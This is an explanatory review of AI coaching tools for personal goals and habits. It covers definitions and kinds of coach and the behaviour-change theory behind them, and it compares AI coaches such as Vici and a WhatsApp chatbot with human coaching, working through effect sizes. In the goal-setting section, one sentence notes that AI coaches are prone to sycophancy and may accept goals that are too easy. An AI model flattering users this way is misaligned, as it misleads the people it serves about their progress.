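# AI coaching for personal goals, habits and self-management: what the evidence shows

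## What AI coaching is and how its effects are measured

An AI coach is software that helps a person set, plan, pursue or review goals through conversation or prompts. Some are built for the purpose, such as a fitness app that writes a weekly training plan and comments on the user's sleep. Others are general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which people use as coaches by asking for help with a habit, a timetable or a career decision.

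Most AI coaching tools imitate human coaching. The International Coaching Federation (ICF), a professional body that certifies human coaches, describes coaching as "partnering with clients in a thought-provoking and creative process". In practice, the coach asks questions, provides structure and follows up on goals the client chooses. Early AI coaches followed fixed scripts. AI coaching developed faster after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and many products are now on sale.

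### Definition and borders

Definitions of AI coaching vary in breadth. Passmore, Tee and Rutschmann (2025), in *‘Getting better all the time’*, define an AI coaching agent as a program that converses in natural language to enhance the user's "personal responsibility, self-awareness and choicefulness". They wanted to distinguish coaching from bots that instruct or pass on knowledge. Read strictly, their definition excludes an app that only provides workouts and reminders. The International Coaching Federation's *Artificial Intelligence Coaching Framework and Standards* (2024) include such an app. They count habit-building quizzes and e-mail prompts about a goal as coaching services because these can nudge clients and shape their behaviour. The broader definition suits the question of whether people reach their goals, since a well-timed reminder can change what someone does without making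 them more self-aware.

Coaching differs from therapy, which treats mental illness or distress; from tutoring, which teaches a subject the tutor already knows; and from companion chatbots, which offer company for its own sake. Developers take most care to distinguish coaching from therapy. *GROW* (Shah, Lalwani and Salam, 2026) describes a coach for university students that does not diagnose or treat, and whose dashboard always shows links to counselling services and crisis lines. Yet the coach uses techniques from Acceptance and Commitment Therapy, a form of psychotherapy, and its sample conversation opens with an offer of emotional support. The distinctions are even weaker with a general chatbot, where one conversation can move from a revision timetable to an explanation of calculus to consolation after a bad exam.

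### Kinds of AI coach

The designers of a scripted chatbot write the whole conversation in advance as a decision tree, and each answer from the user determines the next branch. Terblanche, of Stellenbosch Business School, based a design framework for such coaches on the principles of expert systems, which are programs that encode specialists' rules for a narrow task. In it, Terblanche recommends giving the chatbot a single coaching task, such as goal attainment (how far a person has got towards a stated goal). A script keeps the conversation on topic but has no branch for answers the designers didn't anticipate.

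Hybrid chatbots are designed to fix this. De Haan, Terblanche and Nowack (2026), in *A randomised controlled comparison of the effectiveness of human and AI chatbot*, tested one that managers used through WhatsApp. A script set the order of topics, and a language model (a system trained to produce text) wrote individual questions and summaries based on what the manager had already written.

A coach built on a large language model generates every reply, and its developers steer it with written instructions called prompts. The company evoach made its coach, Alpina, by instructing GPT-4 Turbo to act as a professional business coach and not give advice. GROW runs on an OpenAI model with separate prompts for getting acquainted, setting goals and following up. AIMY is another purpose-built coach, from the digital coaching company CoachHub. The ICF's German chapter joined CoachHub's advisory group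 on AI, according to Learning News' *CoachHub and ICF Germany Partner to Shape the Future of AI Coaching*.

Adaptive reminder systems use data from a phone or wearable to decide what to send and when. The most prominent in late 2026 is Google Health Coach, which is built on the Gemini models and which Google released worldwide in May 2026 at $9.99 a month. It can draw on sleep and fitness data, food logs, local weather and, if the user shares them, medical records. It also holds conversations, so it belongs to two of these kinds. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google's Fitbit Edge tracker arrives with Gemini coaching software* that the $179.99 wristband reached shops on October 27 and that its coach needs the subscription. Subscribers who don't want the coaching can turn it off, as Persaud (2026) explains in *Don't like Google Health's AI Coach?*.

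A general chatbot can act as a coach if the user gives it a suitable prompt. Walker (2026), in *I turned ChatGPT into my personal development powerhouse*, recommends a website of free prompts for personal growth, and Tom's Guide's *7 ChatGPT prompts that can help you build better habits* offers a shorter list. Schwartz (2026), in *I asked ChatGPT to brief me every morning*, describes scheduled tasks, which let ChatGPT send reminders and briefings at set times, so check-ins no longer depend on the user remembering to open the app. Users of a general chatbot still choose the coaching method themselves or copy one from a magazine, so two people "using ChatGPT as a coach" may be doing quite different things.

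### One coaching cycle

Coaching is a repeating cycle in which the person chooses a goal, makes it specific, plans, acts, checks in and revises. Shah and colleagues include a sample conversation for GROW that shows what the software does in the early steps.

GROW begins with questions about the student's course, personality and ways of coping with setbacks, and uses the answers to adjust the tone and length of later replies. The student then completes a short survey about what they value in four areas: work or education, relationships, personal growth or health, and leisure. The student in the example, a final-year computer scientist, values success and good grades, and rates how closely their current actions match that value as 3 on a scale from 1 to 7. GROW then suggests several areas for a first goal, including sleep and study rhythm, and the student picks stress relief.

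The next questions follow the SMART formula, under which a goal should be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. The student's goal narrows from "stress relief" to playing the guitar, then to ten minutes of guitar, and then to ten minutes every day for a week. GROW then prompts the student to plan for busy days, and the student decides to keep the guitar near the bed. The program can also add two check-ins to the student's Google Calendar, one halfway through the week and one near the end, in free slots at the student's preferred time of day.

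Google's coach does more of the planning itself. According to Google's help page, the user first discusses their goals, starting point and obstacles. The coach then sets weekly targets and recommends workouts, and each day it suggests a focus based on the user's progress, physical readiness and the weather.

The user does the activity, and the software mostly keeps records. GROW has no sensor, so its only record of the guitar playing is what the student types. Google's app collects data from the watch and lets the user log by voice or photo and tick off exercises during a workout.

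The student returns to GROW for the check-in, often after a calendar or e-mail reminder, and reports what happened. The language model estimates progress from this account and updates the dashboard. GROW never starts a conversation, because its designers wanted to respect students' autonomy. Google's coach, by contrast, messages users in the morning about sleep and readiness, after a workout, and in the evening with a recap.

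The last step in the coaching cycle is revising the goal or plan. When a student reports difficulty, GROW offers a brief reflection and asks whether to keep or change the goal. The student can also pause or extend it. Users of Google's coach can report a disruption, such as a trip or an injured foot, and get an adjusted plan, or they can leave the plan altogether.

### What counts as success

The ICF's standards accept evidence of effectiveness ranging from client feedback to formal experiments, and let providers certify their own products. Several members of the working group behind the standards were affiliated with AI coaching firms. Certification is therefore weak evidence that an AI coach works, and studies that measure what happened to users are better evidence.

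Passmore and colleagues point to a scheme from training research with four levels: whether people liked the training, whether they learned from it, whether they behaved differently afterwards, and whether their work improved. Results can differ between levels, since a person may enjoy a coach and learn something about goals without doing anything new.

Many coaching studies rely on users' own ratings of their progress. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) had employed adults set three career goals and, two weeks later, rate statements such as "I feel like I am on track with my goal plan" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Each person's score was the average of nine answers, three for each goal. De Haan and colleagues instead calculated goal attainment by multiplying success by the difficulty of the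 goal, so the term can refer to different measures in different studies. Self-ratings suit personal goals because other people may not know enough to judge progress, but they can be biased by wishful thinking or a desire to be kind to a coach that seemed helpful.

Self-ratings of progress can be checked against ratings by other people. In the study by de Haan and colleagues, 81 of the 114 participants let their line managers rate progress on the same goals. The two sets of ratings were only weakly correlated, at 0.18 for the first goal and 0.29 for the second, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Managers see only part of what an employee does, so the low correlations do not prove the employees wrong, but results based only on self-ratings deserve some caution.

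Outside judges can also rate the coach. Passmore and colleagues asked four ICF assessors to mark transcripts of 17 sessions with the chatbot Alpina against the standards for human coaches. Such marks measure how closely a chatbot follows accepted practice, but not whether its clients reached their goals.

Recorded behaviour, such as steps from a tracker or weight from a scale, does not depend on participants' memory or goodwill. But it covers only outcomes that a device can measure, which exclude whether someone has chosen the right career. Recording can also fail in practice. De Haan and colleagues required participants to own a smartwatch so that they could measure heart rhythms during the coaching, but obtained full data for only 14 people, too few to compare the human coaches with the chatbot.

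### How trials isolate the effect of a coach

People who download a coaching app have often just decided to change, and some would have made progress without it. Randomised trials address this by randomly choosing which participants get the coach. With enough participants, the groups start out similar in motivation, free time and other ways, so a later difference between them is due to the coach or to chance.

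The meaning of that difference depends on what the comparison group did. A waiting-list control group gets nothing until the trial is over. De Haan and colleagues had their waiting group fill in the same questionnaires as everyone else and gave them a human coach a month later. This design compares the whole package of attention, reflection, expectation and software with ordinary life. It can overstate the package's effect, since people who know that help is coming may put off their own efforts until it arrives.

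An active control gives the comparison group another activity, so the trial isolates what the AI adds. Schimpf and colleagues used two comparison groups. One typed in goals with no support, and the other first answered written questions on the topics the chatbot covered. If people coached by a chatbot do better than the first group but no better than the second, a worksheet might have worked as well. Effects measured against a waiting list therefore should not be ranked alongside effects measured against an active control. In both designs, participants know whether they are talking to a chatbot, so their expectations may affect their self-ratings.

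Dropout can make randomised groups less comparable. Schimpf and colleagues assigned 517 people to three groups and analysed the 323 who finished both sessions and passed the attention checks. Losses between the two sessions were similar across the groups, but 53 of the 84 people who quit during the first session were in the group given a written questionnaire, which required at least 20 minutes. Those who finished it may have been unusually patient or keen, which would make the questionnaire look more effective than it is.

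Participants can stop using a coach without leaving the study. De Haan and colleagues contacted participants by e-mail, text and telephone until everyone had completed the second questionnaire, including people who had never used their coach. This allows two analyses. The first, called intention-to-treat, compares everyone in the groups to which they were randomly assigned. The second includes only people who used what they were offered. Of the 37 managers in the chatbot group, 12 made no real use of it. For success on the first goal, the chatbot's advantage over the waiting list was 0.20 (in the units explained below) with all 37 included and 0.42 with only the 25 users, though neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero.

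The analysis of users gives the larger number but loses the protection of randomisation, because people who keep using a chatbot may differ from those who give up on it. It gives a hint of what the tool might do for people who keep using it. An employer or health service would want to know the average effect of offering the tool, which the analysis of everyone assigned estimates.

### Reading an effect size

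Studies use different scales, so researchers convert results into an effect size, usually Cohen's d. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. In the trial by Schimpf and colleagues, the chatbot group averaged 3.45 for goal progress and the group without support averaged 3.02. The standard deviations, which measure the spread, were 1.35 and 1.22. To combine them, square each, take the average and then the square root:

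√((1.35² + 1.22²) / 2) ≈ 1.29

d = (3.45 − 3.02) / 1.29 ≈ 0.33

By a common rule of thumb, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, so this effect is between small and medium. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the chatbot group did better than about 63 per cent of the group without support, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. If one person were picked at random from each group, the chatbot user would have the better score about 59 times in 100.

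Both averages were below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so the typical participant in each group leaned towards disagreeing that they had made much progress. The effect size, d, doesn't show this because it measures only the difference between the groups.

The estimate is also imprecise. With a little over 100 people in each group, the data are compatible with a true effect anywhere from about 0.06, which hardly anyone would notice, to about 0.6. Smaller trials are less precise. De Haan and colleagues designed their trial to detect an effect of 0.70, which required 34 people per group. A trial needs roughly 145 per group to have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.33, so a small trial that finds no significant benefit may have missed a modest one.

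## What behaviour-change theory predicts

Decades of research on goals suggest that an AI coach should have modest effects. Most people who ask a coach for help already want to change, and wanting it more only partly helps them do it. In a meta-analysis, *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) pooled the results of 47 experiments that had strengthened people's intentions. An increase in intention of 0.66 standard deviations (d) led to a change in behaviour of only 0.36. Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms that help people act on their intentions, and an AI coach can use all of them.

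Someone who types "I should exercise more" into a chatbot hasn't said how much more or when, and the word "should" leaves it unclear whether the person wants to exercise or feels guilty about not exercising.

### Specific goals

Goal-setting theory, developed by the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, holds that people perform better with a specific, difficult goal than with a vague one such as "do your best", provided they are committed to the goal and able to reach it. According to Schimpf and colleagues' summary of the theory, clear goals focus attention, increase effort, help people persist and prompt them to find effective strategies. In the example, the coach might help turn the wish into a brisk 15-minute walk on five days a week, so that by Thursday evening the user can tell whether they are behind.

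Schimpf and colleagues cite an average effect of 0.34 on behaviour for goal-setting interventions. Their own chatbot had a similar effect compared with no support.

An AI coach should be good at making goals specific, since it only has to keep asking how much, how often and by when. It is more likely to struggle with making them difficult enough. AI systems are prone to sycophancy, or agreeing with and praising users more than the facts support, so a coach might accept a goal that is too easy to do much good. Specific targets also suit some goals better than others. Locke and Latham advise people who face a complex, unfamiliar task to aim at learning how to do it before they aim at a result. A coach that uses the SMART formula for a career change may therefore set the target too early.

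### Tracking progress

According to control theory, people pursue goals by comparing their current state with a standard and acting when they notice a gap, much as a thermostat regulates a room. Harkin, Webb and colleagues (2016) tested this idea in *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?*, which pooled 138 randomised experiments with almost 20,000 participants. The interventions led people to monitor their progress much more often (d = 1.98) and improved goal attainment (d = 0.40).

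The true benefit may be smaller, because studies with disappointing results often stay unpublished. A statistical correction for missing studies reduced the estimate to 0.19. Harkin and colleagues considered this correction too severe, because it can underestimate an effect when results vary widely between studies, as they did here. The average effect in the 70 studies with at least 35 people in each group was 0.33.

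Monitoring may help partly because people often avoid finding out how they are doing. Few keep track of what they eat or how much energy their household uses. An AI coach connected to a watch can collect some of this information automatically. That shouldn't weaken the effect, because Harkin and colleagues found that passive monitoring, in which people receive information without seeking it out, worked as well as active monitoring. The effect was larger when people kept a physical record (0.43, compared with 0.29 without one), perhaps because written figures are harder to ignore.

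The coach also needs to track what it is trying to change. Monitoring a behaviour improved that behaviour by 0.79, and monitoring an outcome such as weight improved that outcome by 0.62, but monitoring one had no reliable effect on the other. In the example, the coach should count walks, since a weekly weigh-in would do little to get the user walking. Monitoring had a larger effect on physical activity (0.59) than on weight (0.30) or diet (0.23), so AI coaches should show larger effects in trials of exercise than in trials of dieting.

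Immediate feedback on behaviour increased the benefit of tracking more than delayed feedback did, which favours software that can respond at any hour. Prompts to review goals did not reliably increase it, although reviewing goals is a standard step in coaching. Tracking can also backfire. In one trial that Harkin and colleagues describe, people who monitored their sun exposure with a UV meter spent more time in the sun and had worse sunburn than people without a meter.

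### If-then plans

A person with a clear goal and good records can still fail to go for the walk. An implementation intention, or if-then plan, helps by linking a situation to an action: "If X happens, then I will do Y." Gollwitzer and Oettingen explain that this strong link lets the situation trigger the action, so the person doesn't have to decide again each time. In *HabitWalk*, Baretta, Gillmann and colleagues (2024) asked inactive adults in Switzerland to choose a daily event, such as finishing lunch, as the cue for a 15-minute brisk walk. The same plan would suit the user in the example.

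Estimates of how well these plans work have fallen. Gollwitzer and Sheeran's 2006 meta-analysis of 94 tests found an average effect size of 0.65. A 2024 meta-analysis of 642 tests by Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, summarised in The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions*, found an effect size of 0.36 overall and 0.27 for behaviour. One correction for publication bias barely changed the overall figure, while another reduced it to 0.15.

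Results from field studies vary just as much. In a study of 114 women at an English medical practice, 92 per cent of those who planned when, where and how to book a cervical screening attended it, compared with 69 per cent of the others. Before a primary election in Pennsylvania, researchers had callers ask people to plan their trip to the polling station. Turnout was 43.8 per cent among people assigned to get a call and 42.9 per cent among those who weren't, though many of the first group never answered.

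If-then plans seem to work better than schedules. *Psychology of Planning* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2025) reviews the conditions under which plans work. According to the news site Silicon Canals, it gives an average effect of 0.29 for plans in the form of a schedule ("at 1 p.m. I will walk") and 0.43 for if-then plans. A coach that only puts walks in a calendar is therefore using the weaker form. A better one would ask what usually happens just before the user is free to walk, and what they will do if it rains.

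Plans also work only if the person has some motivation. In studies of physical activity, they had almost no effect on people with little intention to exercise. An AI coach can produce a plan for anyone who asks, including someone who says they should exercise more because a relative complained. That person may like the plan but never carry it out.

### Repetition and habit

If the user walks after lunch often enough, the walk may become a habit. *Creatures of habit*, an article on changing clinicians' behaviour, describes how repeating a behaviour in a stable setting gradually shifts control of it from beliefs and intentions to cues in the surroundings. The mark of a habit is automaticity, the degree to which a situation triggers a behaviour without deliberate thought. Researchers usually measure it by asking people how far they agree with statements about the behaviour, such as that it is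 something they "do without thinking".

A popular belief holds that a habit takes 21 days to form. The evidence points to a much longer time, as Singh, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Time to Form a Habit*, found when they reviewed 20 studies of health habits. Only four of these measured how long the process took:

| Study | Behaviour | Typical time | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lally and colleagues (2010) | Healthy eating, drinking water or exercise | Median 66 days | 18 to 254 days |
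| Keller and colleagues | Healthy eating | Median 59 days | 4 to 335 days |
| Lally and colleagues, earlier study | Healthy eating and self-weighing | Mean 91 days | Not given |
| Fournier and colleagues | Daily stretching | Mean 106 days in the morning, 154 in the evening | Not given |

The studies used different definitions of a formed habit. Lally and colleagues counted the days until automaticity had nearly levelled off, while participants in their earlier study estimated how long the habit had taken to form. Only 23 per cent of the people in Keller's study reached its threshold, and the median of 59 days covers just those people. Singh and colleagues rated most of the 20 studies as having a high risk of bias.

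Habit scores rose by 0.69 between the start and end of the interventions, but this figure includes any change that would have happened anyway. Baretta and colleagues cite a review of ten randomised trials of physical activity in which the effect on habit strength was 0.31.

On these figures, the walk after lunch might take two to five months to become automatic, if it ever does. An AI coach could help the user choose a cue that occurs every day and keep going through the dull middle weeks. But a two-week trial, like the one by Schimpf and colleagues, can show only whether the coach got people started.

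### Reasons for pursuing a goal

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory is about why people pursue their goals. Someone might walk every day because a doctor or partner insists (external motivation), because they feel guilty when they skip it (introjected), because they value their health (identified) or because they enjoy walking (intrinsic). The theory predicts that people sustain their effort longer when their reasons are identified or intrinsic.

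The psychologists Kennon Sheldon and Andrew Elliot called this quality self-concordance: how far a person pursues a goal from interest and conviction rather than pressure or guilt. Researchers ask people to rate each kind of motive and then calculate:

self-concordance = (intrinsic + identified) − (introjected + external)

With ratings from 1 to 5, scores run from −8 to +8, the range Schimpf and colleagues report. Suppose the user rates enjoyment 2, the value of health 5, guilt 4 and pressure from other people 3. The score is (2 + 5) − (4 + 3) = 0. A lukewarm person who rates all four motives at 3 also scores 0, so the total doesn't distinguish them from the user, who is torn. Studies of coaching therefore need to report the four ratings as well as the total.

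Self-determination theory covers far more than goals, including teaching, management and medical care, so no single effect size sums up the evidence for it as 0.40 does for monitoring. It still implies that an AI coach can help users choose goals that suit them by asking about their values, as GROW's survey does, and by offering a real choice of activities. In the example, a good coach would ask about the "should" before suggesting a number of walks, because the user might prefer swimming. The theory gives less support to coaches that set the goal themselves or send messages that make people feel guilty.

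### Accountability

In 2011 David Mohr and colleagues proposed a model called supportive accountability to explain why people stick with online health programmes better when a human supports them. Felt accountability is a person's sense that they will have to answer to someone or something for their progress. In the model, this accountability helps when the supporter seems trustworthy, kind and competent, and the two have agreed in advance what the person will do. People who are already strongly motivated need less of it. The user in the example might agree to report the week's walks to the coach every Friday.

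The monitoring experiments give some idea of how much reporting could add. Harkin and colleagues found that monitoring progress had an effect on goal attainment of 0.55 when people did it in public, 0.47 when they did it privately but reported the results, and 0.19 when they kept the results to themselves. These figures come from different studies that also varied in other ways, so the gap may overstate the benefit of reporting. They also don't show why reporting helped. People may have felt more committed or accountable, or they may have wanted to look good or please the researchers.

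It's less clear that software can have the same effect. Mohr's model concerns human supporters, who can be disappointed or impressed. But Schimpf and colleagues point to research in which people applied social norms to machines that communicated in ordinary language. If users respond to an AI coach this way, they should feel some accountability to it, particularly if it remembers what they promised and asks about it later. Students have to start each conversation with GROW, so they should feel less accountable to it than to a coach that messages them first. The effect may also fade once users discover that nothing happens when they ignore a message.

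Many AI coaches use several of these mechanisms at once. Bloom, a research app for physical activity, combines a chatbot with goal setting, planning, activity tracking and notifications (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, *Bloom*, 2026). Combining techniques makes sense, since Harkin and colleagues found larger effects when monitoring came with goal setting, planning or feedback. But a trial of the whole app can't show which part worked, or whether one part undermined another.

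### Do reminders help or hinder habits?

Reminders are the clearest case in which one mechanism may undermine another. *Beyond self-tracking and reminders* (Stawarz, Cox and Blandford, 2015), a four-week study, found that relying on reminders helped people repeat a behaviour but hindered habit formation. Cues based on events, such as finishing a meal, increased automaticity more. A likely explanation is that people who act when their phone buzzes learn to respond to the phone. However, four weeks is early in habit formation, and the reminders might have had less effect after three months.

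Research on memory gives a reason to expect that reminders speed up habit formation, rather than hinder it, by increasing the number of repetitions. *Theory-based habit modeling for enhancing behavior prediction in behavior change support systems* describes a model in which a new behaviour gradually becomes harder to recall, while reminders and repetition make it easier again. While the habit of a lunchtime walk is weak, a person can simply forget to go, and a reminder prevents that. Once the habit is strong, lunch is enough to prompt the walk.

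Evidence from exercise is inconclusive. The review of ten trials that Baretta and colleagues cite found no significant benefit of prompts for exercise habits. In HabitWalk, an app sent each participant a reminder on a random half of 105 days. On a separately chosen random half, it asked them in the morning to write a sentence committing themselves to the walk. Reminders and commitments seemed to strengthen the habit when they came on the same day. This result is tentative because the study had only 24 participants, whose habits developed in very different ways.

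An experiment on vocabulary learning gives more reason for concern. *Smartphone-based study reminders can be a double-edged sword* (Nobbe, Breitwieser and colleagues, 2024) followed 85 German pupils aged 10 to 12 for 36 days. All watched a video about the benefits of spreading out their studying. Some also received reminders on about 16 of the days, while the control group received none. The learning app recorded when each pupil studied.

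The control group, who never had reminders, studied on 71 per cent of days. The reminded pupils studied on 69 per cent of days with a reminder and 60 per cent of days without one. Reminders therefore only brought them up to about the control group's level, and on days without a reminder they were significantly less likely to study than the control group. An app developer who saw only the reminded pupils' figures would miss this and conclude that reminders worked. The two groups did about equally well in vocabulary tests.

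Nobbe and colleagues interpret this as overreliance. The gap on days without reminders also seemed to widen over time, though this could have been due to chance. The pupils may instead have taken the lack of a reminder as permission to skip a day, which would be more a misunderstanding than a loss of ability. Children studying for school tests may also respond differently from adults who have chosen their own goals.

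The content of a reminder may explain some of the disagreement. HabitWalk's messages drew attention to the cue by mentioning the event that the participant had chosen. Nobbe and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which pupils made if-then plans for studying vocabulary. The plans slowed the usual decline in studying, and reminders of the plans increased studying further. In the example, "lunch will be over soon, so get ready for your walk" should therefore strengthen the habit more than "time to walk!"

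Personalised coaching creates a similar problem when it varies the activity, because habits form through repetition in a stable setting. A coach that suggests yoga on Monday, a run on Tuesday and rest on Wednesday gives the user little to repeat. Google's coach changes its suggestions from day to day, and Jörke and colleagues found that the Bloom app produced more varied plans with a language model than without one. This variety may still keep exercise interesting and keep a plan workable when circumstances change.

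### Does reporting weaken a person's own motives?

Accountability can also lower self-concordance. Suppose the user reports to the coach every Friday and begins to dread admitting to a missed walk. Guilt rises from 4 to 5 and outside pressure from 3 to 5, while enjoyment and the value of health stay the same. The self-concordance score falls from 0 to (2 + 5) − (5 + 5) = −3. The step count would not reveal this problem if the user were still walking as much as before, and they may even be walking more than ever.

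Reporting might do more damage if it also reduced enjoyment. Experiments by Deci and others found that people who are paid for an activity they already enjoy often do less of it once the payment stops. Psychologists say that external rewards crowd out a person's own motives. A weekly report to a chatbot is a much weaker pressure than money, so it may have no such effect. Reminders could add to the pressure, since Nobbe and colleagues note that people sometimes feel guilty about needing them.

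Mohr's model suggests that a coach might avoid the problem if the user helps decide what to report and sees the coach as on their side. The report may then feel like part of the user's own plan, and accountability could help them through the first unpleasant weeks until they start to enjoy the walks. A coach that sets the targets itself and comments on every failure is more likely to replace the user's reasons with its own demands. Schimpf and colleagues measured both felt accountability and self-concordance, but two weeks is probably too short for accountability to weaken self-concordance.

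### What should happen when the coach stops

These disagreements lead to different predictions about what people will do without the coach. To test those predictions, researchers would need to switch off the coach for a randomly chosen group and keep measuring behaviour for some weeks, alongside a group that never had a coach. If the user in the example goes from five walks a week to three after the coach stops, that could be a lasting gain or a loss, depending on how often similar people who never had a coach walk.

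If the coach has helped to build a habit, people should stay more active than those who never had a coach. If it only provided prompts and an audience, their activity should fall back to the level of people who never had one. A fall below that level would be evidence of dependence, meaning reliance that leaves a person less able or willing to manage without the tool. Nobbe and colleagues' results resemble this last pattern, but their pupils were still receiving reminders on other days, so they had reason to expect more reminders.

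A coach that stops after two weeks should have little lasting effect, because few people will have formed a habit by then. After four or five months, many more should continue without help. If reminders merely prevent forgetting, people who received them for that long should do at least as well once coaching ends as those who didn't, because they will have repeated the behaviour more often. If people have instead learned to respond to the phone, the reminded group should perform the behaviour more often than the other group until the reminders stop, and less often afterwards. It should also score lower on automaticity than people who repeated the behaviour equally often after an event such as lunch. Reminders that mention the event, or that gradually become less frequent, should reduce the drop.

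Accountability should produce a faster change. People feel accountable only while they expect to report, so any benefit from accountability alone should disappear soon after the last check-in. If reporting has also crowded out people's own motives, their ratings of guilt and pressure should rise and their enjoyment should fall before the coaching ends. The largest drops should then occur among people who enjoyed the activity at the start, since they had the most to lose. If reporting has instead helped people discover that they like walking, their enjoyment should rise during the coaching and they should keep walking after it ends.

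A single trial could test both conflicts. Researchers could randomly assign each person to either plain reminders or plans based on a daily event, and to either weekly reports or a private log. Another group would receive no coaching. After about five months, the researchers would end the coaching and follow participants for two more months. An activity tracker would record the walks, and short questionnaires would measure automaticity and the four kinds of motive before and after the coaching ended.

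## Trials against human coaches and against no coaching

Human coaches use many of the same mechanisms as AI coaches, so trials of human coaching give a rough benchmark for AI coaching.

### The benchmark from human coaching

De Haan and Nilsson (2023), in *What Can We Know About the Effectiveness of Coaching*, pooled 39 samples from randomised trials of workplace, executive and life coaching, with 2,528 participants in total. On average, people with a coach did better than the comparison groups, with a Hedges' g of 0.59. Hedges' g is Cohen's d corrected for small samples and is interpreted the same way. For progress on goals, the average across ten samples was 0.82.

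These figures are probably too high. About four-fifths of the trials had fewer than 100 participants, and a correction for unpublished results reduced the overall estimate to 0.32. The effect was 0.62 when clients rated themselves but 0.29 when other people rated them. Results varied so much between trials that De Haan and Nilsson would expect the effect in a new trial to fall anywhere from −0.19 to 1.38.

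A reasonable benchmark is therefore an effect size of about 0.3 to 0.6, and perhaps more when clients judge their own goals. That isn't far above the 0.40 that Harkin and colleagues found for simply monitoring progress.

Two other results suggest that software might come close to human coaches. Trials with more sessions did not have reliably larger effects, so a coach may not need many hours to be useful. The coach's training also made no clear difference. The average effect was 0.62 with certified coaches and 0.51 with student coaches, though only four samples had student coaches and their average was not statistically distinguishable from zero. If a student following a coaching method can do nearly as well as a professional, a program following the same method might too.

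### Vici, a scripted coach for students

Vici was a scripted chatbot on the messaging app Telegram. In the first conversation it asked how important and realistic the user's goals were, and helped the user commit to specific actions. In later conversations it asked about progress and obstacles and offered a chance to change the plan. It had no other functions. It followed the design framework of Terblanche, who led the research on it.

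*Coaching at Scale* (Terblanche, Molyn and colleagues, 2022) randomly assigned 268 undergraduates at a British business school to the Vici chatbot or a control group, with 134 in each. Each student named two challenging goals, such as an average mark of 75 per cent. The Vici group had to use the chatbot at least once a month for six months. The control group received a fact sheet about goals, well-being, resilience and stress.

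Both groups filled in a survey at the start, every month for six months, and once more three months later. The researchers scored goal attainment as success multiplied by difficulty, averaged over the two goals. The effect sizes below come from the published averages and standard deviations:

| Time since the start | Vici group | Control group | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 28.1 | 27.5 | 0.04 |
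| 1 month | 25.6 | 28.0 | −0.16 |
| 3 months | 34.0 | 33.8 | 0.01 |
| 6 months | 40.8 | 35.9 | 0.26 |
| 9 months | 43.7 | 34.0 | 0.48 |

For the first three months, Vici made no difference. Then the control group stopped improving while the Vici group continued. Terblanche and colleagues report an effect size of 0.60 for the final difference, but the formula used earlier gives 0.48 from their averages and standard deviations. They suggest that Vici's questions caused the early dip, perhaps by making students more realistic about how far they had to go. The later advantage fits control theory, since the chatbot kept students comparing their progress with their goals after their enthusiasm had worn off.

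Vici had no detectable effect on well-being, resilience or stress. At the end of the trial, well-being scores averaged 47.3 in the Vici group and 47.6 in the control group. In De Haan and Nilsson's analysis, by contrast, human coaching improved well-being by 0.61. Terblanche and colleagues attribute the difference to Vici's narrow purpose and the lack of a supportive relationship.

Dropout makes the gain on goals less certain. By the second survey, 37 of the 134 students in the Vici group had left the analysis, compared with 13 in the control group. The results cover only the 75 Vici students and 94 control students who remained at the end. Students who kept talking to a scripted chatbot for half a year were probably more organised than most, which would bias the results in Vici's favour by an unknown amount.

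Students who used Vici more often also made more progress. More coaching may have helped them, but motivated students may have been more likely both to use Vici and to make progress, and students who had made progress may have been more eager to report it.

### Vici and human coaches in separate trials

A second paper, *Comparing artificial intelligence and human coaching goal attainment efficacy* (Terblanche, Molyn and colleagues, 2022), compares Vici's results with those of an earlier trial of human coaches. In that trial, in 2017 and 2018, 105 business students were offered six monthly one-hour Skype sessions, each with their own accredited coach, and another 105 had no coach. The students rated their goals in the same way as in the Vici trial. At the last survey, those with human coaches averaged 41.15 and those with Vici averaged 41.11. The paper concludes that the AI coach was as effective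 as the human coaches.

This comparison is much weaker than it looks because the two trials randomised students separately. Randomisation made each coached group similar to its own control group, but the students of 2017 may have differed from those of 2019. The Vici trial also overlapped with the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, which could have changed what students wanted or were able to do. To stay in the trials, students with human coaches had to attend all six sessions, while students with Vici had to use it once a month for as long as they liked. In the last three months, human coaching had ended but Vici was still available.

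Comparing each coached group with its own control group is fairer. In the published figures, the advantage at six months was 0.53 for human coaching and 0.30 for Vici. Three months later it was 0.21 for human coaching and 0.37 for Vici, so which kind of coach appears better depends on when the groups are compared. The ranking changed mainly because the control group in the human-coaching trial improved from 33.5 to 37.7, while the coached students stayed at about 41.

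The two papers also disagree about the Vici trial. One has 94 students in the control group and the other has 73. They also give different final averages for the 75 students who used Vici. In the second paper, 94 is the number of students with human coaches, so one of the figures may be a copying error. Vici's final advantage is 0.48 on one set of figures and 0.37 on the other.

### A direct test with managers

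In May 2024, De Haan and colleagues compared human and AI coaching directly. They randomly assigned 114 managers, nearly all from one international education company, to a human coach on Zoom, the hybrid chatbot on WhatsApp or a waiting list. The managers were 39 years old on average and came from 34 countries. Both coached groups were meant to spend an hour a week on coaching for four weeks. The human coaches had an average of 14.5 years' experience.

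At the end of the month, managers with a human coach rated their success on their first goal at 65 per cent on average. The chatbot group's average was 55 per cent and the waiting list's was 50 per cent. The effect sizes compare each coached group with the waiting list, and positive numbers mean an improvement:

| Outcome | Human coach | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Success on first goal | 0.63 | 0.20 |
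| Success on second goal | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| Lower stress | 0.52 | −0.01 |
| Cognitive hardiness (coping well under pressure) | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Self-efficacy (belief in one's own ability) | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Human coaching had statistically significant benefits for both goals, stress and self-efficacy. The chatbot had a significant advantage only in self-efficacy, probably because of how the groups happened to be formed. The chatbot group's self-efficacy barely rose during the month (0.05), and its advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other differences between participants.

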